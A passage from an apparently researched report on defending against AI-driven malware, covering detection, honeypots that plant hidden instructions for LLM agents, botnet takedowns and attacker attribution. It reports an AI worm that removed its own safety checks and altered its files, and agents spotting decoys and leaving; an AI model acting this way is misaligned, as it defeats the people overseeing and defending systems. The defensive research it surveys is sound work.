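These results don't directly contradict Hopper's, because Larroche didn't retest it. Hopper looks for a specific change in access, while the three retested detectors look for unusual connections in general. But Hopper's results come from one company that had carefully limited its employees' access, and Hopper's researchers wrote all but one of the attacks. Larroche's conclusion that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem" is a safer guide for an ordinary organisation. Defenders need to catch only one malicious login to start an investigation, but they have to find it among the false alarms.

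### Programs, model files and processor load

Defenders can watch what programs do on the infected machine. Windows can record the text of a script written in PowerShell, its built-in command language, when the script runs, including commands that exist only in memory. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) describes an experiment that ran model-written scripts on a virtual machine and checked these records against detection rules. This approach suits malware that writes new code for each victim, because a script whose text matches no known file still has to perform its operations on the same operating system. The study also notes that a script can closely resemble known malware yet fail because of a small error, and such a failure can leave a record.

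A language model also has to be stored somewhere, and Splunk has published a rule that reports new files in formats commonly used for local models. Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* describes this rule and two others. One checks for programs that run local models, and the other checks for internet address lookups by such programs, which malware with its own model might never make.

All three are "hunting" rules, which analysts use to search for possible problems. According to Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, the rule that looks for running programs is off by default and raises no alert when it finds a match. This is sensible because the rules are mainly meant to find AI tools that employees use without approval, and most matches will have nothing to do with an attack. A sudden transfer of many gigabytes between two office computers would be more unusual, but it could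 be a backup.

Processor load is the least tested of these signs. Processors have built-in counters that record low-level events, and some researchers use them to recognise malware. The main assumption, according to *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), is that malware of the same family behaves similarly even when its code differs. One detector the paper reviews caught more than 45% of the malware that an earlier design had missed.

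Running a language model should also leave a recognisable pattern, because the processor repeats the same kind of calculation for every word. But an employee asking a local model to summarise a meeting would produce much the same pattern. Canale and Soulis found a similar problem with rules based on a program's behaviour, using harmless programs built to resemble agents. No public test appears to have measured how well defenders can tell a malicious local model from a legitimate one by its use of memory or a graphics processor.

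### One infected machine among 500

A sign of intrusion is much less useful when many harmless machines also show it. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines. Employees run local models on 500 of them for legitimate reasons, and malware runs a local model on one other machine. An alarm that detects local models perfectly will flag 501 machines, only one of which has the malware.

Suppose analysts also look for a second sign, such as an unusual login, that always appears on the infected machine and on 1% of harmless ones. If the two signs are independent on harmless machines, about five of the 500 legitimate users will show both. Analysts then have about six machines to check, including the infected one.

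| What raises the alarm | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| A local model | 500 | 1 in 501 |
| The second sign | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| Both signs, if independent | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| Both signs, if 10% of legitimate users show the second | 50 | 1 in 51 |
| Both signs, after removing 450 unneeded models | 0.5 | 2 in 3 |

The case in the fourth row is a realistic worry because the people who run local models are often developers, who also log in to many servers and write scripts. Their machines may show the second sign far more often than an accountant's would, so a security team should measure that sign's false-alarm rate among these users rather than across the whole organisation.

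The last row suggests that if only 50 employees need a local model, removing it from the other 450 employees' computers is an easy way to make each remaining alarm much more likely to indicate a real intrusion.

The example optimistically assumes that the infected machine always shows both signs. If it showed the second sign only half the time, defenders who required both would miss the infection half the time, and about one in 11 of their alarms would be right on average.

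The same reasoning applies to the scan detector. Four failures in a row push a source's score above 99, but if only one source in 10,000 is a scanner, the probability that this source is one is about 2.5%, not 99%.

### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine, account or file that nobody needs for their work. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem, because the 500 employees who run local models have no reason to touch them. Security scanners and administrators who open one by mistake may still trigger alerts, but a team can usually identify these false alarms quickly.

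Decoys on the open internet are attacked constantly, so researchers looking for AI agents must separate them from ordinary bots. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up deliberately weak servers at ten internet addresses for Palisade Research. The servers' output included hidden instructions for language models, such as to run a particular meaningless command. A simple bot would not understand the request. A person might, but would usually take several seconds to read it and reply, while the agents in preliminary tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

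In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, eight of which appeared to involve AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports a slightly earlier count of seven potential agents that had passed only the instruction test and one that had also replied fast enough. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed about 16.6 million interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from seven addresses, so there may have been even fewer attackers.

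These figures don't show how common AI attackers were. The servers could identify an agent only if it followed the planted instruction, and models have become better at ignoring such instructions. An agent sent to attack a specific company would have no reason to visit these servers. The count also ended just as the operations in Anthropic's latest misuse report began.

Newer decoys require an agent to do something revealing to get what it wants, rather than relying on it to obey a hidden instruction. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built such services in *Say Shibboleth*. For instance, a fake deployment system hands over worthless passwords only after the visitor writes a record explaining the change. About 90% of the time, the researchers could identify which of 15 models had written such text. In a separate test, they were right 92% of the time about which of four harnesses (the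 software that connects a model to its tools) the agent was using.

The decoy collects all of this evidence itself, so the method needs no cooperation from an AI provider. However, the method can only recognise models and harnesses that the researchers have already studied. The percentages measure how well it identifies agents that used the decoy, not how many agents in a network would find the decoy.

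Agents sometimes recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included a list of clues, and in 19% without the list. *Honeyval* (2026) describes tests in which agents, including two commercial coding agents, could report that they had spotted a decoy and leave. Researchers running a decoy on the open internet would lose most of what they hoped to learn if the agent left, but inside a company the agent's first contact with the decoy has already alerted the defenders.

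A bigger problem inside a company is getting the agent to contact a decoy. If 20 of 1,000 machines are decoys, an intruder that contacts 30 machines at random has about a 45% chance of reaching at least one, and one that contacts 100 has an 87% chance. An agent that chooses targets from saved logins would not contact machines at random, so the decoys would have to appear in what it reads. Pasquini and colleagues' AgentSnare takes a similar approach, adding fake files and services based on what the attacker has done so far. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes drawing agents into an isolated copy of a system, where they cannot harm the real one.

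### Agents against defended networks

Most of the detection rates above come from tests with human attackers, simulated logins or older worms. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say researchers know almost nothing about the signs attacking agents leave. They expect agents to be harder to recognise than human intruders, who tend to develop habits. An agent can vary its methods and may use the same administrative tools as a company's own agents.

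The report also argues that each barrier inside a network forces the attacker to try again, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. The Toronto worm made about 44 failed attacks in an average week. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, they would have had a 36% chance of noticing at least one that week. At 5% per attack, the chance would have been 90%. A sensor that misses most attacks can still be useful while models fail this often, provided it doesn't produce more false alarms than the team can handle.

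Tests of attacking agents have mostly measured how far the agent gets rather than how soon someone notices it. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the institute stressed the result showed success only against small, weakly defended networks.

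*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a more realistic setting, a live network of several Windows machines with endpoint protection. It compares agents that work alone with agents that follow an expert's plan. It treats the protection as one of the agents' obstacles, so it still mainly studies the attacker's performance. The most useful missing measurement is how often, and how quickly, an ordinary security team with ordinary tools would catch an agent like the Toronto worm.

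Defenders may also catch an intrusion without learning that a model directed it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that AI assistance leaves no visible sign in the records of many incidents. In one case, Sophos could prove that the attacker had used AI, but only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device that its investigators could examine. The lack of evidence makes AI attacks hard to count, but a team can still isolate an infected machine without knowing whether a model chose its commands.

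### Limiting access

Restricting what each machine and account can reach can stop an intruder outright or make them easier to detect. Some of the best data on this comes from Hopper, which simulated an attacker who had taken over the computer of each of 50 randomly chosen Dropbox employees and wanted to reach a highly sensitive server. The simulation found no sequence of logins that led there from ten of the computers. From another 27, the attacker could get there only by making at least one login of a kind that no legitimate user had made before.

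From the remaining 13 computers, an attacker could reach the server by a route that legitimate users had already taken, without making a new kind of connection. Hopper still detected most such attacks in the tests.

Dropbox had deliberately limited employees to the machines they needed for work. The study had no comparison group with looser rules, so it can't show how much this policy contributed to the result. But Ho and colleagues warn that Hopper would work less well in an organisation where many employees have broad access, because an intruder might never need to switch accounts. They think such an organisation would gain more from tightening permissions than from any detector.

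The simulations also covered only logins. A firewall that prevents two machines from connecting would stop attacks on software flaws as well. The best measurements of this come from simulations by Chernikova's group, in which dividing a retailer's network greatly reduced the spread of a WannaCry-like worm. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access, an approach known as zero trust, but they didn't test either against their own worm.

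Some practical evidence suggests that blocking intruders early delays break-ins. The larger laboratory in the scan-detector study automatically blocked outside addresses that its existing system had flagged. Its staff told Jung and colleagues that an attacker usually broke into one of the laboratory's machines within a few hours when the blocking failed, compared with days to weeks when it worked. This is the staff's own estimate, and it concerns attacks from outside more than 20 years ago. The laboratory also could not block every source the new detector identified, because the detector flagged nearly 14,000 in the one-day test and the laboratory's equipment couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day.

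## What past takedowns depended on

One organisation can clean its own network, but it can do little about malware that has reached thousands of homes and companies. Stopping such malware usually requires a takedown, a coordinated action to disable it on many machines at once. Most past takedowns targeted botnets, which are networks of infected machines under one operator's control. Defenders typically used the botnet's control channel to count the infected machines, cut them off from the operator and, in some cases, delete the malware.

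### Conficker

If defenders cut off a botnet's operators but don't clean the infected machines, the operators may regain control of some of them, as happened with the 2008 worm Conficker. Every day, infected machines tried to contact 250 new domains whose names were generated by a formula. The attackers needed to register only one of these to send instructions, so an industry working group had to register or block all 250. In March 2009, the group made two small mistakes that let the attackers update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could pass updates from machine to machine.

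The group still kept most of the botnet out of the attackers' hands, and they eventually abandoned it. The seized domains led to sinkholes, which recorded most of the infected machines for almost six years. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. After a peak around the end of 2010, infections fell roughly exponentially:

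*I*(*t*) = *H* · exp(−δ*t*)

Here *H* is the number of infections at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then, and δ is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a δ of 0.009, so its infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, infections take about a year and a half to halve and almost five years to fall by 90%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Because some machines caught the worm again, δ measures clean-up minus new infections.

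Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better against Conficker than others. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. That would have been a mistake, since 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a much more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records.

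If machines infected with Conficker had not tried to contact those domains, the working group would have had nothing to block and no sinkhole data. Researchers could still have seen the worm trying to infect other machines, but their count of infected machines would have been much less complete.

### GameOver Zeus and Emotet

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, was harder to disable because the machines it infected passed instructions to each other. Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects data on infections, says the malware also used a layer of proxies and generated 1,000 domains a week as a fallback.

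In late May 2014, US authorities obtained court orders that let them replace the operators' infrastructure with a substitute server. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015) shows how much continuing work this took. Domain registries had to redirect the backup domains, including ones nobody had registered yet, and at first internet providers also had to block those ending in .ru, Russia's national suffix. The court was still renewing the order 15 months later.

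By July 2014, all or nearly all of the active machines infected with Gameover Zeus were contacting only the substitute server, and the number of infections had fallen by 31%, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. More than two-thirds of the machines still had the malware, but its operators could no longer reach them. Keizer, a technology journalist, reported that the operators had been spreading a new version since at least 10 July, about six weeks after the takedown.

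The operation also disabled CryptoLocker, ransomware that could not encrypt newly infected computers once it lost contact with its servers. Ransomware that did not need a server would have kept encrypting them.

Emotet was a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. Infected machines contacted its control servers about every 15 minutes. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced an Emotet update on one of those servers with their own file. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and list of servers, so infected machines contacted the police instead of the operators.

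A computer infected with Emotet had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the file. The Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) reports that about 2,000 US computers received it in the first three and a half weeks, while more than 45,000 appeared to be infected. The file did not remove any ransomware or password stealer that Emotet had already installed.

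Hasherezade and Segura analysed the police file and found a routine that would uninstall Emotet after 25 April 2021. Once a machine had the file, the removal needed no further contact. According to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*, roughly one million computers were affected.

Emotet returned on 14 November, less than seven months later. Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* links its return to Trickbot, another botnet, whose operators had worked with Emotet's. By March 2022, the revived botnet had about 130,000 machines, compared with more than 1.6 million before the takedown, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). The takedown had achieved a lot, but the people behind Emotet could still build a new network.

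Authorities have used similar methods on other botnets. In 2011, they used a substitute server to stop the Coreflood malware from running, and the Justice Department reported that the US botnet shrank by nearly 90%. In 2023, the FBI redirected the traffic of Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and instructed the machines to download an uninstaller, according to the Justice Department.

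### PlugX

Of these cases, PlugX is the closest to malware without an operator. It is a family of remote-control programs. US investigators attribute one version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group they say the Chinese government pays. That version spread without instructions by copying itself to USB drives and from there to other Windows computers, but each copy also tried to contact one fixed internet address.

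By September 2023, no server was answering at that address. Aimé and Meslay took it over for $7 on behalf of the French security company Sekoia (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests per second. Over six months, they recorded more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries. The daily count of 90,000 to 100,000 is a better guide to the number of machines, because many machines change addresses over time.

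The malware had no reliable way to check who was sending its commands, so anyone else who acquired the address could have taken control of the machines. It had a built-in command to delete itself, which the researchers could trigger with a single reply. However, this left USB drives infected, and plugging one in could infect the computer again. Aimé and Meslay also developed a program that could clean a drive, but only if the drive was plugged in when the program ran. The program would also have changed files on people's drives, so the campaign mostly used the deletion command.

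Sekoia left the legal decision to each country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infections, but only ten carried out a clean-up. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address. Either many infected machines shared an address, or the same machines kept coming back.

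The United States ran its own operation with the French police. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, when an infected computer contacted the server, investigators asked for its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, sent the deletion command. The FBI had first tested the command to make sure it didn't affect legitimate files.

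The operation cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks under nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the Justice Department. That is about 33 a day. After nearly four months, the daily rate had not dropped, and the FBI believed that many machines still had the malware. If the same machines had contacted the server every day, the operation would have cleaned nearly all of them within days. The steady rate suggests that some infected machines rarely went online or that USB drives kept infecting new ones.

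If infected computers had not contacted the server, investigators could not have counted the infections from outside or sent the deletion command. They would also have needed a different warrant, because this one covered computers to be identified when they contacted the server. SecurityWeek points out that copies on air-gapped networks were already out of reach.

### Routers and television boxes

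Recent takedowns have focused on home devices, whose owners rarely notice an infection. In May 2025, US authorities seized the websites of Anyproxy and 5socks, which sold access to hijacked routers. Two months later, Google sued the operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million Android devices.

In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets. One was Kimwolf, which Anthropic's researchers used to estimate how many copies of a language model hijacked devices could run. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the four botnets had more than three million devices in total, and investigators seized domains and virtual servers. Canada and Germany also targeted the people who ran the botnets, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In July, the FBI and Google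 took down NetNut, a network that relayed traffic through other people's devices (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).

The largest action of the autumn targeted XCPE, a backdoor on more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the backdoor and sold access to criminals, who used the owners' internet connections for advertising fraud and to hide the source of other traffic. Google took legal action to take down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. Experts involved expected this to cut the botnet's access to another ten million compromised devices, according to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026).

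The takedown did not remove the backdoor. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that if an owner deletes it, the box reinstalls it from firmware at the next restart. This matters less while the backdoor receives no commands. If the boxes had been running malware that chose its own steps, seizing the servers would not have stopped it.

### Why removing some copies may not last

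Mozi is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019 and spread through known software flaws and weak passwords. Its devices pass instructions to one another, and each one supplies the malware to the devices it infects. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced Mozi with a harmless program. Many people considered it dead, but it has kept running without any sign of an operator.

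The Mozi botnet was still infecting devices in 2025. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019, although differences in method make the figures hard to compare. The researchers found no new instructions or versions of the malware, and the newest flaw that the malware exploited dated from 2022.

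Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was about two days. To keep its total steady, Mozi must have infected thousands of devices a day, some probably for the second or third time. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues think this may have happened because someone added outdated devices to the network.

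In the basic epidemic model, a worm can recover from such losses quickly. Suppose a worm has settled at a stable number of infections and a takedown removes 90% of them without fixing the weaknesses it exploits. If the remaining copies can initially double every two days, the worm will be back to 90% of its old level in about 13 days. Removing 99% delays this by only another week. AI worms can also recover from a few remaining copies. In the Toronto experiment, a second outbreak began from one copy that the researchers had missed.

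Only 83 devices in the Mozi botnet, or 0.02% of the network, stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the other devices had them in their contact lists. Removing these 83 might break up the network, but the remaining devices could still look for victims on their own.

Researchers could count Mozi infections without relying on a control server because copies of Mozi contacted one another and, unlike those of a more selective worm, tried to infect random addresses.

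| Case | What defenders used | Effect on infections | What happened later | What required the malware's channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Domains | Fell 37% a year in the median country after 2010 | Nearly a million infections after six years | Cutting off the operators, most of the counting |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Substitute server, domains | Fell 31% by July | New version within about six weeks | Cutting off the operators, counting |
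| Emotet, 2021 | Control servers, the malware's updates | About a million computers received an uninstaller | Returned within seven months | Cutting off the operators, counting, deletion |
| Mozi, 2023 | The malware's updates | Unclear | About 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025 | Delivering the replacement |
| PlugX, 2023–2025 | One abandoned address | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned | Infected USB drives remained | Counting, deletion |
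| XCPE, 2026 | Domains and servers | No removal from the boxes | Too early to know | Cutting off the operators |

### What defenders could still use

The best substitute for the malware's channel is the software maker's own update channel. Microsoft already sends out a removal tool with Windows updates, and it doesn't need the malware to contact anyone. Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates and automatic clean-up among the strongest tools. Their main evidence comes from Conficker. Users of unlicensed software often turn updates off, and countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with little. This is a correlation, but it held after the researchers accounted for each country's technological development.

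Malware can interfere with updates. Conficker, for example, turned off Windows updates and several antivirus products. A machine that is cleaned but not protected may also be reinfected. The Honeynet Project, a security research group, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines caught Conficker again after a restart, so it developed a "vaccination" tool to prevent this.

Internet providers can block traffic, warn customers or disconnect infected machines. Blocking control domains, as providers did with GameOver Zeus, would not stop malware that doesn't use them. Providers could still filter attacks that cross their networks and identify customers whose devices are searching for victims. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were soon reinfected, although both providers had relatively few Conficker infections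 at the peak. These measures would do little against a worm that stayed inside one company's network.

A recall makes sense when the malware is part of the device, as with XCPE. Replacing 1.3 million boxes would cost about $72 million at $55 each, the price Anthropic's researchers paid for similar ones, and someone would have to persuade the owners to send them back. Google banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, but this protects only future buyers. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) notes that as of 8 November, Google had not published removal instructions for boxes already sold.

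If malware downloaded a model's weights from a public website such as Hugging Face for each new victim, the site could remove them. No known takedown has tried this. It could slow the malware's spread, but it would also inconvenience legitimate users and wouldn't affect copies that already had the weights. The malware could also get the weights from other infected machines, and there could be too many of those to shut down. Mohammed and colleagues found 165,989 addresses supplying the Mozi malware, while another active botnet had seven, few enough to shut down.

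That leaves cleaning machines one at a time, which requires no contact with the malware but a great deal of work. The Conficker Working Group said its biggest failure was not cleaning infected machines. But in Finland, where the government and internet providers have worked together since 2005 to notify and help infected customers, infection rates have been consistently low.

### Remedies that spread by themselves

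If cleaning every machine by hand is too slow, a program that spreads like a worm could do it. Someone tried this with Welchia, also called Nachi, in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It was also supposed to delete itself in 2004.

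Welchia sent so many test messages while searching for computers to infect that it overloaded networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. It also disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Its author may have meant well, but no one had agreed to have their computer restarted or their network filled with traffic.

The idea has returned with AI. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark responded to the Toronto worm by suggesting that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He doesn't describe how these defensive agents would work or who would be responsible for them.

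The legal obstacles are considerable. The law that the FBI cited against PlugX also makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a program or command. It defines damage broadly enough that deleting a program or forcing a restart could qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that many US operations against botnets have instead relied on search and seizure warrants. The rule behind the Emotet and PlugX warrants covers computers that someone has already damaged. But a roaming agent would probably have to enter healthy computers to find the infected ones, and many of those would be in other countries.

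Supporters could answer that owners might agree to a clean-up in advance, as they do with automatic updates. Governments could also change the law, and might do so if a worm caused enough damage. Consent is the better solution, but it would miss many of the machines that most need cleaning. The people who still had Conficker after six years were unlikely to sign up for a clean-up service.

Letting a defensive agent decide what to do also creates technical problems. The FBI could test the PlugX deletion command beforehand because it did the same thing on every computer. An agent that wrote a new remedy for each machine might delete something important on one of them, and no test could cover every case. The Toronto worm sometimes removed its own safety checks, so a defensive agent might not stay within its limits either. Attackers might also try to take control of the agent.

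Developers could reduce these risks by allowing the agent only a few tested actions, limiting how fast it searches and giving it an expiry date. But an agent that searches slowly may not catch a fast worm, and one that breaks in through software flaws cannot enter a machine if the worm has already patched them.

These objections are much weaker inside a single organisation. The owner can authorise the agent and install it on every machine beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to break in or spread. It could isolate a suspicious machine within seconds and let a person decide whether to delete anything.

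## How attackers are identified without control servers

An organisation can remove malware without learning who sent it, but police and governments usually want to know. A control server is one of the best places to start, because somebody paid for it and logged in to it. Malware that never contacts a server removes that lead, but in several of the best-known worm cases, investigators had enough other leads to identify the attacker.

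### How, what and who

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the attackers got in and what their tools did, the operational level covers the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who is responsible and why. Investigators can often settle tactical questions from files and logs, but they need judgement to choose between competing hypotheses about motive, so the answers tend to become less certain from one level to the next.

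Investigators might establish within a day that a worm entered a shipping firm through an update to its accounting software. After a month, they might conclude that a disciplined team built it to damage companies in one country. They may need an intercepted phone call to determine whether a government gave the order.

Traces on a victim's disk rarely reveal a motive, so other sources matter most at the strategic level. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators combined digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which few private companies could have done.

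### Clues other than servers

The control channel can provide clues to an attacker's identity even when the server's address can't be traced to them. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they presented evidence that the group's control infrastructure was active only during weekday office hours in Shanghai, with a break at lunchtime.

Malware can also contain clues about who made it. The security company CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because the attackers had compiled most of their programs during Russian working hours. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, a spying tool, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. Careto, another spying tool, contained Spanish slang. Malware from an operation called Ouroboros searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would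 interest a government more than a thief.

Attackers also make mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous forgot to turn on Tor, a service that hides a user's internet address, before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had compromised. Payments can also leave records, and friends or accomplices sometimes reveal who the attacker is.

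Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language easy to fake, but resources are harder. Anyone can put a Spanish word in a program, but few groups could have obtained the type of centrifuge needed to test Stuxnet.

### How investigators traced five worms

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm from a computer at MIT, which disguised its origin. The worm's only outside signal was addressed to Berkeley, so it would have pointed to the wrong university even if a programming error hadn't blocked it. While explaining to *The New York Times* that the worm had been a mistake, a friend of Morris accidentally revealed his initials, "rtm", and a reporter identified him by looking them up in an online directory. Cornell later found early versions of the worm in backups of Morris's account.

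Sasser, a worm that began crashing Windows computers at the end of April 2004, led to an arrest within about a week. Acquaintances of its author asked Microsoft about a reward. The company checked their information and passed it to the police, who arrested 18-year-old Sven Jaschan in northern Germany. He confessed. There was also a clue in Netsky, an email worm he had written. One version contained a boast that its author had made Sasser too. Microsoft paid the informants $250,000 after his conviction.

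The attackers behind WannaCry had left traces in earlier attacks. Three days after the outbreak, Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with a backdoor used by Lazarus, a North Korean group. In 2018, US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. They linked him to the group through email and social media accounts, reused code, and internet addresses from several operations, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Much of this evidence came from intrusions that did have control servers. The ransom payments helped less. Anyone could watch the three Bitcoin addresses that received them, but in August 2017 the attackers emptied those addresses and began converting the money into a currency designed to hide transactions.

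NotPetya spread without instructions, but the attackers first had to break into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and deliver the worm through its updates. ESET linked that intrusion to a group, now usually called Sandworm, that had attacked Ukraine before. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

Investigators used Stuxnet's infection records to identify its first victims, but not the attackers. The case against the United States and Israel rests largely on capability and motive. Rid and Buchanan note that the worm used four or five previously unknown software flaws and required hard-to-get details about Iran's centrifuges. They doubt that anyone but a government could have tested it. In 2012, *The New York Times* published a detailed account of the operation based on statements from anonymous officials,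 but neither government has formally acknowledged the operation.

| Worm | What became public | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | Analyses of the code, Cornell's inquiry, the trial | Little of importance |
| Sasser | The arrest, confession and conviction | The informants' names, which Microsoft withheld |
| WannaCry | Shared code, a 179-page FBI statement | Intelligence behind governments' accusations in 2017 |
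| NotPetya | Security companies' research, six officers' names and alleged roles | Intelligence behind governments' accusations in 2018, and much of how prosecutors identified the officers |
| Stuxnet | Detailed analyses of the code, anonymous officials' accounts | Any official account of who ordered it |

Governments often keep evidence secret to protect their sources. Rid and Buchanan argue that they should release more of it, because details make an accusation more credible, allow outsiders to improve on it and help other organisations defend themselves. Releasing evidence would be harder without control servers, because a government can often show domain registrations and server logs in court but may not be able to reveal an informant or an intercepted call.

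### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, affecting the Games' website, ticketing and Wi-Fi. It collected passwords on each machine and used them to spread to others without waiting for commands.

Within days, security companies had published similarities between Olympic Destroyer and malware from North Korea, China and Russia. The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus. Programs often contain a block of data recording which tools a developer used to build them, and the block in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in a Lazarus program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the block with the rest of Olympic Destroyer. The code relied on newer tools than the block listed, so somebody must have copied the block to mislead analysts.

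A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the possibility of planted evidence matters. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects, and one of them, group A, leaves a certain clue in half of its attacks. If other groups leave it by chance in only 1% of theirs, the clue is 50 times as likely if A is guilty. That raises the probability of A's guilt from 20% to about 93%. But if there is also a 10% chance that another group would plant the clue, the clue is only about 4.6 times as likely if A is guilty, and the probability falls to 53%. Clues that one person could have planted together should not count as independent evidence.

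Analysts found a better lead on who was behind Olympic Destroyer in the preparations for the attack. Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, traced malicious documents connected with the attack to a domain also used in the 2016 attacks on US state election systems. This infrastructure helped correct the earlier misattribution, even though the destructive program did not depend on a control server. The 2020 charges against the six Russian officers also covered Olympic Destroyer.

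### What a local agent would change

An agent on the victim's machine would remove several of these clues. It has no server to trace, its activity doesn't follow an operator's working hours, and no operator is connecting to it who might forget to turn on Tor. Its choice of targets may also be less informative. When an operator goes straight to a ministry's files on gas pipelines, investigators learn something about that operator's interests, but an agent told only to find valuable documents might take the same files simply because it came across them.

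Attackers who don't use control servers would still have to build the malware, test it and get it into the first machine, as NotPetya's attackers did through M.E.Doc. Compilation times and old usernames could still reveal who they are. An extortionist would also need a way to receive money, and a spy would need to collect the stolen data.

A captured agent could also contain evidence that ordinary malware lacks. If the model's weights are still on the disk, investigators can compute a hash, a short value derived from a file's contents, and compare it with the hashes of public models. A match would identify the model almost beyond doubt, but not the attacker. If 30 of 40 capable groups use the same open-weight model, for example, identifying it rules out only ten. Weights that the attackers had trained further would be more useful, because finding the same modified weights in two attacks would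 link the attacks, much as shared modules linked Stuxnet and Duqu.

The agent's prompts may be the best evidence. A few search terms revealed the purpose of Ouroboros, whereas a prompt might state the goal in full sentences and list which organisations to avoid. The agent's tools could contain code from an earlier campaign, and its logs could show which targets it chose for itself. Investigators could also run the captured agent on an isolated network to see how it behaves, although it might not make the same choices again.

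This evidence could be lost or faked. The Toronto worm altered its own files, and an attacker could plant a misleading prompt as easily as a word in a foreign language. A local agent would probably make attribution harder mainly in intrusions that people now steer by hand, because it would remove the traces left by their daily work. The difference would be smaller for worms, since Morris and Jaschan did not steer theirs either.

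### Recognising a model by its code

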